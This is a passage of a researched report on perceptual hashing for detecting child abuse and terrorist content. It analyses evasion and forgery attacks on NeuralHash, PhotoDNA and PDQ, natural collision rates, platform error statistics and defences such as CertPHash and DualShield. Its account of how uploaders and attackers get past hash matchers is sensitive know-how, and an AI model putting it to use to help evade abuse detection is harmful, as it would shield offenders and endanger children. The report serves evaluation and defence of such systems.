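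| Hao and colleagues, own database | Hide originals from a pHash search | Hash | About 89 rounds (ImageNet) | LPIPS 0.03 to 0.05 | 94 to 100% |
| Hao and colleagues, live services | Hide originals from image search | Search results, used once to strengthen the attack | Prepared on a local pHash | Greater than in the basic pHash attack | No true matches left in the first ten on TinEye or Bing; partial on Google and Yandex |
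| Zhang and colleagues | Evade pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA | Hash | 70 to 138 rounds | LPIPS 0.21 to 0.49 | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Forge matches on the same hashes | Hash | 59 to 551 rounds | LPIPS 0.29 to 0.48 | 100% |
| Krylov and colleagues | Forge matches on four hashes | Distance | Fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks | Heavy on NeuralHash and PhotoDNA | At best 83%, on NeuralHash |

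## Collisions between unaltered photographs

Even without an attack, a matcher can flag the wrong picture because of a natural collision between two unaltered photographs. How often this happens determines how many innocent users a platform flags by accident.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured collisions between unaltered photographs for NeuralHash and PhotoDNA in a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They hashed 202,599 celebrity portraits from the public CelebA collection and the same number of pictures without people. They chose faces because abuse images often contain them and because phones hold so many. They then looked for matching pairs and judged by eye whether the two pictures looked alike. They counted doubtful cases as correct matches, which lowers the count of false matches.

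### False matches and misses on faces

NeuralHash first gave two different-looking portraits the same hash after about 70,000 evaluations, or roughly $2^{16}$. An ideal 96-bit hash would need about $2^{48}$, or 280 trillion. The whole collection contained 12 false pairs. Neither function produced any among the pictures without people.

PhotoDNA's results depend on the matching threshold, which Microsoft keeps secret. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used Euclidean distances of 150 and 175, the ends of a range that Steinebach had recommended. He had found no false matches below 200 and expected more than 99 per cent of true copies to match. On the portraits, the closest false pair was 144 apart, below both thresholds.

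The collection also contained at least 4,629 images that duplicated or closely resembled another one, so the researchers could count misses too.

| Function and threshold | False pairs | Portraits hashed before the first | Look-alikes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, equal hashes | 12 | about 70,000 | 65% |
| PhotoDNA, distance 150 | 1 | about 131,000 | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, distance 175 | 32 | about 25,000 | 18% |

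At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA made more false matches than NeuralHash, although its hash is 12 times as long. It also missed far fewer look-alikes. Part of that difference comes from the test, which accepted near matches for PhotoDNA but only identical hashes for NeuralHash. Accepting near matches for NeuralHash, as Apple's system may have done, would have reduced its misses but added false matches.

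The miss rates are harder to interpret than the false matches because the look-alikes included separate photographs of one person in almost the same pose. A function designed to find copies of a photograph doesn't have to match those. Steinebach tested processed copies of the same picture, so his 99 per cent and the 76 to 82 per cent here measure somewhat different things.

Blurring made false matches more common. NeuralHash produced 126 false matches with medium blur and 270 with heavy blur, the first after about 3,100 images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel included blurred pictures because people who share abuse images may hide the faces of perpetrators. On unblurred portraits, the older and newer versions of NeuralHash each made 12 false matches, but when the blur covered just the face, the older version made 6 and the newer one made 90. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the two versions'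 results as very similar, which is true only of the unblurred portraits.

According to the researchers, Apple reproduced all of their results, acknowledged the problems and was investigating solutions. They also say, after discussions with Microsoft, that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the deployed version. This largely settles whether they ran the right functions, but leaves open whether other kinds of picture would match as often as celebrity portraits do.

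### The birthday estimate and the effective length

The gap between 70,000 and 280 trillion is easier to understand through the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, $N$ photographs form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. If any two different photographs have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of sharing a hash, as they would with an ideal hash of $n$ bits, the expected number of false pairs is

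$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,2^{-n}.$$

This reaches 1 when $N$ is about $1.4\times2^{n/2}$. The first collision therefore tends to come after roughly $2^{n/2}$ photographs, which gives the figure of $2^{48}$ for 96 bits.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also use the estimate in reverse. They count the false matches and ask how long an ideal hash would have to be to produce that many. Call this the effective length $n'$, and let $q$ be the number of photographs that share a hash with a different-looking one. Each false pair contributes two photographs, so when false matches are rare,

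$$q\approx N(N-1)\,2^{-n'},\qquad n'\approx\log_2\frac{N(N-1)}{q}.$$

Leaving out the 4,629 look-alikes gives $N=197{,}970$. The 12 false NeuralHash pairs give $q=24$, so

$$n'\approx\log_2(1.63\times10^{9})\approx30.6.$$

The paper's figure of 30.7 bits includes the look-alikes. An earlier version, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024), gave 32 bits. PhotoDNA's hash is nominally 1,152 bits long, but its effective length is 34.2 bits at distance 150 and 29.2 bits at distance 175.

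An ideal 30.6-bit hash should produce its first collision after about 50,000 photographs on average, reasonably close to the 70,000 observed. The researchers repeated the NeuralHash test using only 56 of the 96 bits. This produced many more collisions, and the formula predicted their number well.

The hash is effectively shorter than its 96 bits for two reasons. The first is that some bits are biased on faces. Among pictures without people, every bit was 1 between 35 and 65 per cent of the time, but on portraits 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. A bit that is 1 in 80 per cent of portraits matches between two random portraits with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, instead of 0.5. The researchers calculated, though, that biased bits alone would only reduce the number of portraits expected before the first collision from $2^{48}$ to $2^{43.5}$.

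Most of the loss must come from bits that depend on each other, so two portraits that agree on some bits are likely to agree on others. For about 14 per cent of bit pairs, the two bits were equal in less than 40 or more than 60 per cent of the portraits, compared with 0.2 per cent of bit pairs for the pictures without people. This makes sense because the portraits are mostly frontal and all have a head in about the same place.

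### The ImageNet pairs of 2021

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call their work the first to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash. The abstract on the conference page omits the word "natural". This makes the claim even broader, and it doesn't account for the crafted collisions of August 2021.

The narrower claim is also wrong, because Brad Dwyer of Roboflow published two pairs of unaltered ImageNet pictures with equal NeuralHashes on 19 August 2021. One pair showed a nail and a ski, and the other showed a hatchet and a nematode worm. Bhatia and Meng cite his post, as do Abelson and colleagues, and the 2026 paper cites both works. Its new contributions are the much higher collision rate on faces and the false PhotoDNA matches at such small distances.

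Dwyer hashed 1,431,168 pictures to test Apple's accuracy claims. He found 8,272 exact duplicate files and another 595 collisions, which he sorted by hand. Nearly all of the 595 were the same picture at another size, with a different watermark or some other small change, so NeuralHash matched them correctly.

He put the false-match rate at 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but this counts every pair twice. There were about 1.02 trillion distinct pairs, and with $q=4$ the effective length is about 38.9 bits. Two random portraits were therefore about 300 times as likely to match as two random ImageNet pictures. At the ImageNet rate, the 202,599 pictures without people would produce an average of 0.04 false pairs, so finding none is unsurprising and doesn't show that such pictures never collide.

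Apple compared 100 million photographs with hashes of real abuse images and found 3 false matches, but it didn't say how many hashes it used. With 20,000 hashes, it would have found about 4 false matches at the ImageNet rate and about 1,200 at the portrait rate. With a million, it would have found about 195 and 61,000. Either way, the portrait rate is far too high for this comparison, unless Apple's photographs were very unusual.

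None of the independent tests used real abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to such material for help, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted their paper. They accept that CelebA is narrow (over 70 per cent of its pictures show white people, for instance) and that error rates on real material may be "somewhat lower". Judging by Apple's test, they could be hundreds of times lower, but Apple was defending its own product when it reported that figure.

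### Matches against a list

Comparing uploads with a hash list changes the calculation. For $M$ uploads and $L$ listed hashes, there are $M\times L$ comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is

$$F=M\,L\,2^{-n'}.$$

The large-scale estimates in the 2026 paper concern matches among the photographs in a single set. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel project that in a set of 100 million portraits, 5.46 per cent would share a NeuralHash with a different-looking portrait. For PhotoDNA at distance 175, they project 16.1 per cent. They conclude that false positive rates rise steeply as the number of images grows.

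That conclusion holds for a set of photographs compared with itself, but no platform checks its users' photographs against each other. When a platform compares uploads with a list, the chance of wrongly flagging each upload depends on the length of the list. More uploads mean more false matches in total, but not a higher rate. NeuralHash would wrongly flag 5.46 per cent of portraits only if the list had about 100 million entries. With a million entries, it would wrongly flag about 0.06 per cent.

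For PhotoDNA at distance 150, take a billion uploads and a list of a million hashes:

$$F=\frac{10^{9}\times10^{6}}{2^{34.2}}\approx51{,}000.$$

At 175, the same calculation gives about 1.6 million. Both figures depend on the uploads and the listed images resembling each other as much as the celebrity portraits do, which is a strong assumption for a platform where people also share screenshots and photos of meals and landscapes.

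The figure of 51,000 is also statistically weak because it comes from a single false pair. One observed event is compatible with a true average from about 0.025 to 5.6, so the estimate could reasonably be from about 1,300 to 280,000. The 32 false pairs at 175 give a much firmer rate, at least for portraits.

Natural collisions give an attacker another way to forge a match. At 34.2 effective bits, about one portrait in 20,000 would match something on a list of a million portrait-like hashes. An attacker who had the list could search a public photo collection for a match without using gradients or a formula, and the unaltered picture would show no sign of tampering. But the attacker couldn't choose what the picture showed or which hash it matched.

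### One error in 50 billion

PhotoDNA is usually said to have an error rate of 1 in 50 billion. Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, gave Congress this figure as the "expected error rate" but described no test behind it. The European Commission's *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) put the rate of false positives at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote that sentence and trace the number to Farid's testimony.

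In a 2018 article, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also quote, Farid listed the number among the requirements that he, Microsoft and NCMEC had set in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. The other requirements were to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, to classify at least 99 per cent of abuse images correctly, and not to extract or share any identifiable content.

In the SafeToNet Foundation podcast *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), the interviewer read out the same four requirements as terms that the technology companies had discussed before PhotoDNA. Farid agreed that the terms were "set up to fail", and said that any one of them would have been impossible to meet with the technology of the time "and even today". He added that the companies had been trying to solve the wrong problem, so he was probably not judging PhotoDNA. The accounts differ on who set the terms, but in both, 1 in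 50 billion began as a target. Someone may have later tested PhotoDNA against it, but no such test is public.

Whether the portraits contradict the claim depends on what "1 in 50 billion" means. If it means one false match per 50 billion comparisons between two hashes, the expected number of false pairs among the 19.6 billion pairs formed by the 197,970 portraits is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is about a third. The single false pair at distance 150 is compatible with that rate. The 32 pairs at 175 are too many for it, at one in about 610 million comparisons, or some 80 times the claimed rate.

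If it instead means one wrongly flagged image per 50 billion uploads, a billion uploads should produce 0.02 false matches, compared with the estimate of 51,000 for a million listed hashes.

Farid's testimony fits the second meaning better. He compared PhotoDNA with a Facebook system that distinguished pictures of broccoli from pictures of marijuana with 91 per cent accuracy, and said that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude. That comparison works only if both error rates are per image. The 2008 requirement also refers to misclassifying an image.

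An error rate of 1 in 50 billion is much easier to establish per comparison than per image. To show with 95 per cent confidence that errors are rarer than that, a tester needs about 150 billion trials without an error. Comparing about 550,000 photographs with one another would supply that many pairs, but proving the same rate per image would require running 150 billion photographs against the list. So if anyone did measure the figure, they probably measured it per comparison, and readers have since taken it for a rate per image.

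### What the platforms' error rates count

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel support their estimates with the 0.12 per cent false positive rate that Meta reported for 2024. The European Commission's *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) gives the underlying figures. Meta acted on about 1.5 million items of suspected abuse material involving users in the European Union. Users appealed over about 76,900 of them, and Meta restored about 1,800, which is 0.12 per cent of the 1.5 million.

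Meta's figure is the share of its actions that it reversed on appeal. The estimates in the 2026 paper are shares of all the images in a set, nearly all of which match nothing, so the similar size of the two numbers is a coincidence. Meta didn't report how many images it scanned, so a rate per scanned image can't be calculated. Its figure also omits wrongly flagged users who never appealed, and it combines the results of all the detection methods Meta uses. The Commission warned in 2023 that reversal rates don't necessarily match the statistical definition of false positives.

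In 2024, Google's reviewers checked 1,834 items that hash matching had flagged and failed to confirm 10 of them, or 0.54 per cent. This figure is more useful than one based on appeals, though it is still a share of flagged items.

The Commission's data also allow a rough check on the estimate of 51,000 false matches per billion uploads. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material. At the rate for portraits, and with a million listed hashes, those items would have produced about 490,000 false matches, so reviewers would have had to reject about 19 pictures for every one they confirmed. Google's reviewers rejected about 1 in 180. The most likely explanation for the difference is that ordinary uploads collide with listed images much less often than celebrity portraits collide with each other, although Google may use a different hash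 function, and Microsoft's list may be shorter than a million entries or its threshold tighter than 150. Microsoft could test this explanation on its own traffic, but it told the Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate.

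## What uploaders do when known material is blocked

In the experiments described so far, one attacker works on one image, with either a copy of the hash function or the ability to query it repeatedly. Much less is known about what real uploaders do, and most of the evidence comes from the platforms. The best-documented case is the video of the Christchurch mosque attacks of 15 March 2019, which the gunman broadcast live on Facebook.

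### The Christchurch video

Facebook reported in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) that the video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 before the company removed it. It also reported that someone had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, an anonymous message board, before the company learned of the video.

*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook hashed the original video of the Christchurch attack and began matching uploads against it. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they were posted. It therefore stopped about 80 per cent of the copies it found before anyone could see them. The share of all copies must be lower, because these figures leave out any that Facebook never found.

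Reviewing the 1.2 million videos blocked at upload would have taken 20,000 hours at one minute each. That is an eight-hour shift for 2,500 people, about a sixth of Facebook's content reviewers.

The company found more than 800 visually distinct variants of the video, about one for every 1,900 copies removed on the first day. Most uploaders were therefore probably sharing a version that someone else had made. The average is rough, since a few variants may account for most of the copies.

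Facebook shared hashes of the variants through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs a common hash list for its members. GIFCT's *Industry Cooperation* (2019) announced this three days after the attack. The list had previously covered only organisations under United Nations sanctions, and the Christchurch video was the first exception.

The number of Christchurch entries kept growing. In July 2019 the list held just over 200,000 hashes, according to GIFCT (2019), and the forum's first *Transparency Report* put the Christchurch share at 0.6 per cent, or about 1,200. Two years later the share was 5.1 per cent, according to GIFCT's *Transparency Report* (2021). By then the list held 2.3 million hashes, which GIFCT grouped into about 320,000 visually distinct items. The Christchurch share was about 117,000 entries if GIFCT calculated it from all hashes,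 or about 16,000 if it used distinct items. Some of these may be old copies that members added late, so the growth doesn't show how many new versions people were making.

People were still uploading the video. In Facebook's *Nov 13 Press Call Transcript* (2019), Rosen said that the company had detected 4.5 million pieces of content by the end of September, 97 per cent of them before any user reported them. If about 3 million came after the first day, the average was about 15,000 a day, or 1 per cent of the first day's rate. RNZ's *4.5m Christchurch mosque attacks related pieces of content removed from Facebook* (2019) explains that the total includes non-graphic news reports that Facebook would normally have allowed, so even this average may overstate the number of copies.

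The material also remained available on other services. According to Newshub's *March 15 terror attacks the most reported harmful online content* (2023), New Zealand officials received 142 reports about the messaging service Telegram in 2022, more than about any other platform, and 35 per cent of the reported content concerned Christchurch. Uploaders don't need to alter a video if they move to a service that doesn't check for it.

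### How casual copying strains a matcher

Rosen blamed the missed copies on a core of people who repeatedly uploaded versions edited to defeat detection, and on many others who accidentally made matching harder by re-recording or recutting the video. He did not say how many variants came from each group, and Facebook could only infer what uploaders intended.

The second group needs no knowledge of hashing, because small changes add up when people copy copies. Suppose a platform has listed the PDQ hash of one frame, and each re-recording flips 12 of its 256 bits at random. The first copy is then 12 bits from the listed hash, the second about 23 and the third about 33. With a matching threshold of 30, the third copy usually goes unmatched. If the platform also lists the second copy's hash, the third copy is 12 bits from a listed hash and matches. Adding variants to the list therefore works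 well, but each one helps only after somebody has found it.

A large group of uploaders is also more likely to produce the rare copy that escapes detection. If one re-recording in a thousand escapes, 100,000 people who each make one will produce about 100 that do. The group can spread any of these copies, whereas an attacker in a laboratory has to make a particular image escape.

When a platform blocks the copies that match, only the versions that evade the matcher are left for others to download and share. Later uploaders may then evade it without changing anything. Facebook's 300,000 late removals covered 800 variants, an average of about 375 copies each, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Facebook also began matching soundtracks, which could identify a copy whose picture had changed too much to match.

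Uploaders of the Christchurch video could see whether a copy stayed online and try again if it didn't. A failed attempt to upload child abuse images can lead to a police report, so fewer people may be willing to experiment. The Christchurch figures are therefore a poor guide to how often people alter abuse images, although casual copying can change those images too.

### How much known material still appears

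American platforms report suspected abuse to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports containing 61.8 million files. Platforms submitted 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. The other 34.5 million images and videos, about 62 per cent, duplicated other files in the reports. Platforms have reported images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

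These numbers show that people still share the same files on a large scale. They don't show how many of the files hash matching found, because NCMEC's report doesn't break them down by detection method. A file counted as unique may have been on a hash list for years, and a repeated one may have spread widely before anyone listed it.

An older figure comes closer to measuring known material. Facebook found that 90 per cent of the child exploitation content it studied was the same as, or visually similar to, content already reported, according to GMA Network. Facebook's *Preventing Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2021) adds that a few pieces of content, "potentially slightly altered", accounted for many reports. The 90 per cent figure can't be compared directly with the 62 per cent for 2025, because it covers one company and also counts similar-looking files.

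At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its analysts review each file at least three times before listing it. Just over 300 companies submitted reports that year, so most of those companies did not use this list, though they may have used others. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, added 317,101 images and videos to its own list during the year, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. Some newly listed files may have circulated for years before an analyst confirmed them.

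### Reports leave out what escaped

None of these totals can show how well matching works. A platform would report 900,000 images if people uploaded 1 million copies of listed images and its matcher found 90 per cent, or if they uploaded 9 million and it found 10 per cent. A rising total may mean better detection, more uploads or both. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures represent only a level of reporting, not the amount of abuse material online or on a particular platform.

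The proactive rate, Facebook's measure of how much it found before users did, has the same weakness. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) defines it as a share of the content on which the company took action. If the matcher finds 97 of 1,000 illegal images, users report 3 and nobody finds the other 900, the proactive rate is 97 per cent, even though the matcher has found less than 10 per cent of the images. The rate is least informative about the people most likely to evade the matcher, because members of a private group who willingly exchange altered images have little reason to report them.

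Facebook also had a better measure, called prevalence. Reviewers looked at a sample of everything people viewed, whether or not an automated system had flagged it, and judged how much broke the rules. This can reveal images that the matcher missed. But for terrorism and child exploitation, the samples contained so few violations that Facebook could give only an upper limit of 0.04 per cent of views, or 400 in every million. A random sample of about 7,500 views with no violations would give that limit. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million views with no violations, and images that only a few people exchange would still hardly affect the result.

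GIFCT's hash list raises a similar difficulty. The Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, complains in *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* that GIFCT gave the number of hashes but no details of how much content they had helped to block. A longer list is evidence of members' effort but shows little about how uploaders responded to it.

The same selection affects what we know about uploaders. Buckley, Andrus and Williams (2021), in *Understanding the intentions of Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM) sharers*, examined 150 accounts that Facebook had reported to NCMEC. They estimated that more than 75 per cent showed no malicious intent and had shared the material for reasons such as outrage or a misguided joke. People like this have no obvious reason to disguise an image. But Facebook had caught all 150 account holders, and the investigators judged intent partly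 by signs such as hidden identities and suspicious searches. Someone who hid these signs well might look harmless or never enter the sample.

### Material that is not on the list

An offender who wants to share an image on a hash list must alter it and, unless they can test the result, risk a report. The easiest response may be to share a new image instead, which needs no alteration because it would match the list only by accident.

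Much of this material comes from the abuse and coercion of children, and the effort it takes offenders is a terrible measure of the harm to those children. In 2025, NCMEC received an average of 137 reports a day of financial sextortion, 37 per cent more than in 2024. In these cases, offenders obtain sexual images from victims, mostly teenage boys, and then demand money. Hash lists can help only after somebody adds these images. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people list images taken of them before they were 18, and in 2025 it received requests covering more than 273,000 images and videos.

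Generative AI can reduce the effort of making new material. According to IWF (2026), the most convincing material can require powerful hardware and methods that take months to master, but other tools need little expertise. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes subscription services that produce images to each user's specifications, including some images based on known victims. If every customer receives different images, adding one customer's images to a hash list won't block the next customer's.

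The IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, an increase of 14 per cent, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose more than 260-fold to 3,443. If both increases use the same basis, AI-generated images fell by about a third, to 4,586. These made up 1 per cent of the abuse images the IWF recorded, so AI had not replaced other material in what its analysts saw. But the analysts find AI-generated images increasingly hard to tell from photographs, so the count may be too low.

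The American figures are much larger, partly because they include reports of suspected abuse images in data for training AI. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which concerned training data rather than images that AI had produced. About 182,000 reports involved people who possessed AI-generated abuse material or had made or tried to make it.

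None of this shows that offenders turned to AI because of hash matching. The IWF links the growth in videos to the release of several open-source video models in 2025, and people may want new material whether or not platforms block the old.

Platforms also use learned classifiers to find images that are not on any hash list. When a classifier flags a new image and a reviewer confirms it, the platform hashes the image so that the matcher can find later copies. According to its *Transparency Report*, Google may hash newly identified material and add it to its own collection.

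Classifiers miss new material too. Facebook's did not recognise the Christchurch broadcast, and Rosen explained that such systems need many thousands of examples, while videos of this kind were rare. A more sensitive classifier might have flagged thousands of harmless video-game streams and made the real attack hard to find among them. An attacker can also try to fool a classifier, and how hard this is depends on their access to the system, much as it does for matchers.

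### Measuring deliberate evasion

Matching works against people who share known files without trying to evade detection. It blocked more than a million copies of one video in a day, and NCMEC uses it so that analysts don't have to view the same abuse repeatedly. Even a hash function that researchers can defeat in minutes would easily catch these people, so it can remain useful for years.

The number of uploaders who adapt is unknown. Educated Guesswork suggests comparing the share of flagged images that are bit-for-bit copies with the share before perceptual hashing began, which could indicate how common adaptation is. A high share would suggest that few uploaders alter images, though it might also mean that they don't think evasion is worth the trouble. The comparison would miss every image altered well enough to escape detection.

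A better sample would consist of copies found without using the matcher. Police could examine seized collections, or analysts could search the web, and record how many recognisable copies of listed images fail to match. The sample would still mix deliberate evasion with casual editing and miss collections that nobody finds, but it would let platforms estimate how many known images get past them, which they can't do by counting matches.

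## Attempts to make matching harder to evade

An operator who can't tell how many uploaders evade the matcher can still try to make evasion harder. A defence might force uploaders to damage the image visibly, make more queries, use more computing power, or run a greater risk of getting caught. Most defences do only one or two of these, and they usually make the matcher worse at something else.

### Wider thresholds, longer hashes and bigger lists

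A wider matching threshold usually forces an evader to damage the image more, but it also flags more innocent pictures. Jain and colleagues found this with ImageNet pictures, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found it with celebrity portraits.

With a longer hash, the matching threshold can allow a larger share of bits to differ without causing more false matches. Two unrelated pictures differ in about half the bits of an ideal hash, and this share varies less between pairs of pictures as the hash gets longer. An ideal 64-bit hash that tolerates 8 differing bits, or 12.5 per cent, matches an unrelated picture about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. An ideal 256-bit hash could tolerate 78 differing bits, or 30 per cent, and make slightly fewer false matches.

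Real hashes gain less from extra length because their bits depend on each other. On portraits, NeuralHash's 96 bits were equivalent to about 31 independent bits. The extra bits may also be easy to flip. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues found that a few of the wave-pattern weights behind pHash and PDQ are large, while most lie close to the value that separates a 0 from a 1. Extra bits would have to come from finer patterns, whose weights tend to be smaller still.

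Longer hashes also reveal more about the picture. Jain and colleagues warn that this makes them easier to reverse, and that a long enough hash would defeat the purpose of hashing. Madden and colleagues found today's hashes robust to inversion, but in an earlier version of their paper, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024), they stated that an attacker can reconstruct the original images from the hash bits. Others have recovered recognisable outlines from PhotoDNA hashes, which is a good reason not to store more detailed hashes of abuse images.

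Adding altered copies to the list works well against casual sharing, but someone with an automated attack can easily make new ones. A longer list also produces more false matches. In tests by Jain and colleagues, increasing the list from 100,000 to 500,000 entries raised PDQ's false positive rate at their narrowest threshold from about 0.02 to 0.11 per cent.

Jain and colleagues also considered transforming every upload before hashing it, or using a secret selection of wave patterns. They expect that neither would stop a query attack, because the attacker's queries go through the same process, including the secret part. Using other patterns would also make the hash less reliable on ordinary copies, since pHash and PDQ already use the most informative ones.

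### Training a hash to resist small changes

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while training it and teach it to give the right output anyway. DINOHash, a perceptual hash trained this way, may resist the attacks its developers tried, but it isn't guaranteed to resist others. *Double Down on Defense* reports tests in which white-box attacks on DINOHash succeeded every time, though even the smallest of those attacks changed the image a good deal.

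Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, offer a guarantee about how much small changes to a picture can affect its hash. They train a neural network to imitate the hashes of PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash, and penalize it when a small change to a picture could move its hash too far or when small changes could bring the hashes of two different pictures too close together. A further term keeps the training stable.

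The penalties depend on the worst possible change. The developers can't try every change, so they calculate limits on the network's output instead. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a tiny network takes a number between −1 and 2, multiplies it by 2, replaces any negative result with 0, and then multiplies by 3 and by 4. The range of possible values becomes −2 to 4, then 0 to 4, 0 to 12 and finally 0 to 48. Any input in the original range must therefore give an output between 0 and 48.

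The same calculation on the real network gives limits on how far the hash can move. If $f$ is the network, $D$ the distance between hashes and $\varepsilon$ the largest allowed change to any single colour value, a picture $x$ is certified when

$$D(f(x),f(x+\delta))\le\tau\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

If a photograph is certified for a limit $\varepsilon$, no attack that changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can make it evade the matcher, even if the attacker knows everything about the matcher. Yang and colleagues certified all 10,000 of their test photographs for $\varepsilon=8/255$, or 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes even a few pixels by more than 8 steps.

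Yang and colleagues also ran real attacks that went slightly beyond the limit. These evaded an ordinary network on 89 per cent of photographs, an adversarially trained one on 69 per cent and the certified one on 1 per cent. The certified network was less resistant to forged matches, which succeeded on 19 per cent of photographs, compared with 22 per cent for the adversarially trained network and 90 per cent for the ordinary one. They could certify resistance to forgery only for a small network that hashed handwritten digits.

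The computing requirements are modest. Training on photographs took just under six hours on one data-centre graphics processor, compared with 70 minutes for an ordinary network. Once trained, both networks hash images at the same speed.

How much accuracy is lost by making matching harder to evade is disputed. Yang and colleagues measured how well each function separated edited copies from unrelated pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CertPHash scored 0.98, ahead of PhotoDNA (0.93), PDQ (0.92) and NeuralHash (0.84). But all the pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than the 360 by 360 that NeuralHash was designed for. This kind of score is also a poor measure of very rare false matches, which matter most to a platform with billions of uploads.

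Jiang and colleagues found that the bits in the CertPHash version of PDQ varied less between pictures than those in PDQ itself. They measured entropy, which is 1 for a bit that is equally often 0 and 1, and 0 for a bit that never changes. PDQ's bits averaged 1.00, while those of two CertPHash versions averaged 0.50 and 0.43. A bit with entropy 0.43 has the same value in about 91 per cent of pictures. If all 256 bits were that lopsided, two unrelated pictures would differ in only about 42 bits instead of 128.

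*Double Down on Defense* reports that the CertPHash version of PDQ matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures at a threshold of 51 bits, or 20 per cent of the hash. A function that gives nearly the same hash to every picture is very easy to certify against evasion. The CertPHash version of PhotoDNA did better but still matched about 6 per cent of unrelated pairs. The PDQ result may be partly unfair, since Yang and colleagues published certified PDQ results for handwritten digits, not photographs.

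Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler change that needs no training. They mix the wave-pattern weights before turning them into bits, so that no bit depends on a small weight alone. Suppose a hash has two weights, 8 and 0.2, and each bit records whether its weight is above 0. An attacker can flip the second bit by lowering its weight by slightly more than 0.2. Replacing the weights with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, gives about 5.8 and 5.5, so flipping either bit now takes a change of at least about 5.5. Flipping both takes the same total change as before.

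A defence tested by Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of bits an attack could flip in pHash and PDQ hashes by up to 71 per cent for the same change to the image. They report that the hashes kept nearly all their entropy. The defence comes without a guarantee, and they tested its effect on ordinary matching with only 1,000 images.

### Many comparisons under random noise

*Double Down on Defense* describes DualShield, a system that changes how the platform compares pictures without changing the hash function. Before publishing an image, the owner alters it slightly so that later copies will be harder to disguise. When someone uploads a picture, the platform compares it with the published image many times, adding new random noise to both each time.

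An attacker can make a single comparison wrong by pushing the upload just across the matching boundary. Adding noise to both pictures may put many of the comparisons back on the matching side, so the platform compares 100 noisy pairs and goes with the majority. To calculate a guarantee, it then compares another 5,000 noisy pairs and counts how many agree with that decision.

The count gives a lower confidence bound $\underline p$, a cautious estimate of how often noisy pairs agree. If $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, no change to the upload smaller than

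$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$$

can reverse the majority decision. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula works because a slight change to the upload moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of matches can't drop suddenly.

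The experiments used $\sigma=0.10$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. If all 5,000 pairs match, the bound is

$$\underline p=0.001^{1/5000}\approx0.9986.$$

That corresponds to 2.993 standard deviations, so $R\approx0.299$. If only 4,500 pairs match, $\underline p$ falls to about 0.886 and $R$ to about 0.12.

With these settings, 0.299 is the largest possible radius. Seven of the eight hashes tested reached it on average, and NeuralHash came very close. The reported radius of about 0.3 therefore depends more on the settings than on the hashes. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take more than six billion noisy pairs per decision. Adding more noise would also raise the maximum radius, but it would make genuine copies harder to match.

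Because a vote over 100 pairs is quite stable, an attacker with a copy of the system can still test images privately. If an altered image matches in 30 per cent of noisy comparisons, the vote will catch it less than once in 40,000 uploads. A matcher that made only one noisy comparison would be much less predictable. It would catch the same image 30 per cent of the time, with a 97 per cent chance of catching it at least once in ten uploads. That would raise the attacker's risk of being reported, but the matcher would also miss some ordinary copies at random. Madden and colleagues propose another perturbation defence, which deliberately disturbs the hashes themselves.

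### How much DualShield guarantees

*Double Down on Defense* reports tests on eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash and two versions of CertPHash, using pictures from three collections. The average success rate fell from 98.6 to 11.8 per cent for white-box attacks and from 20.6 to 1.3 per cent for black-box attacks, but the guarantee covers almost none of this improvement.

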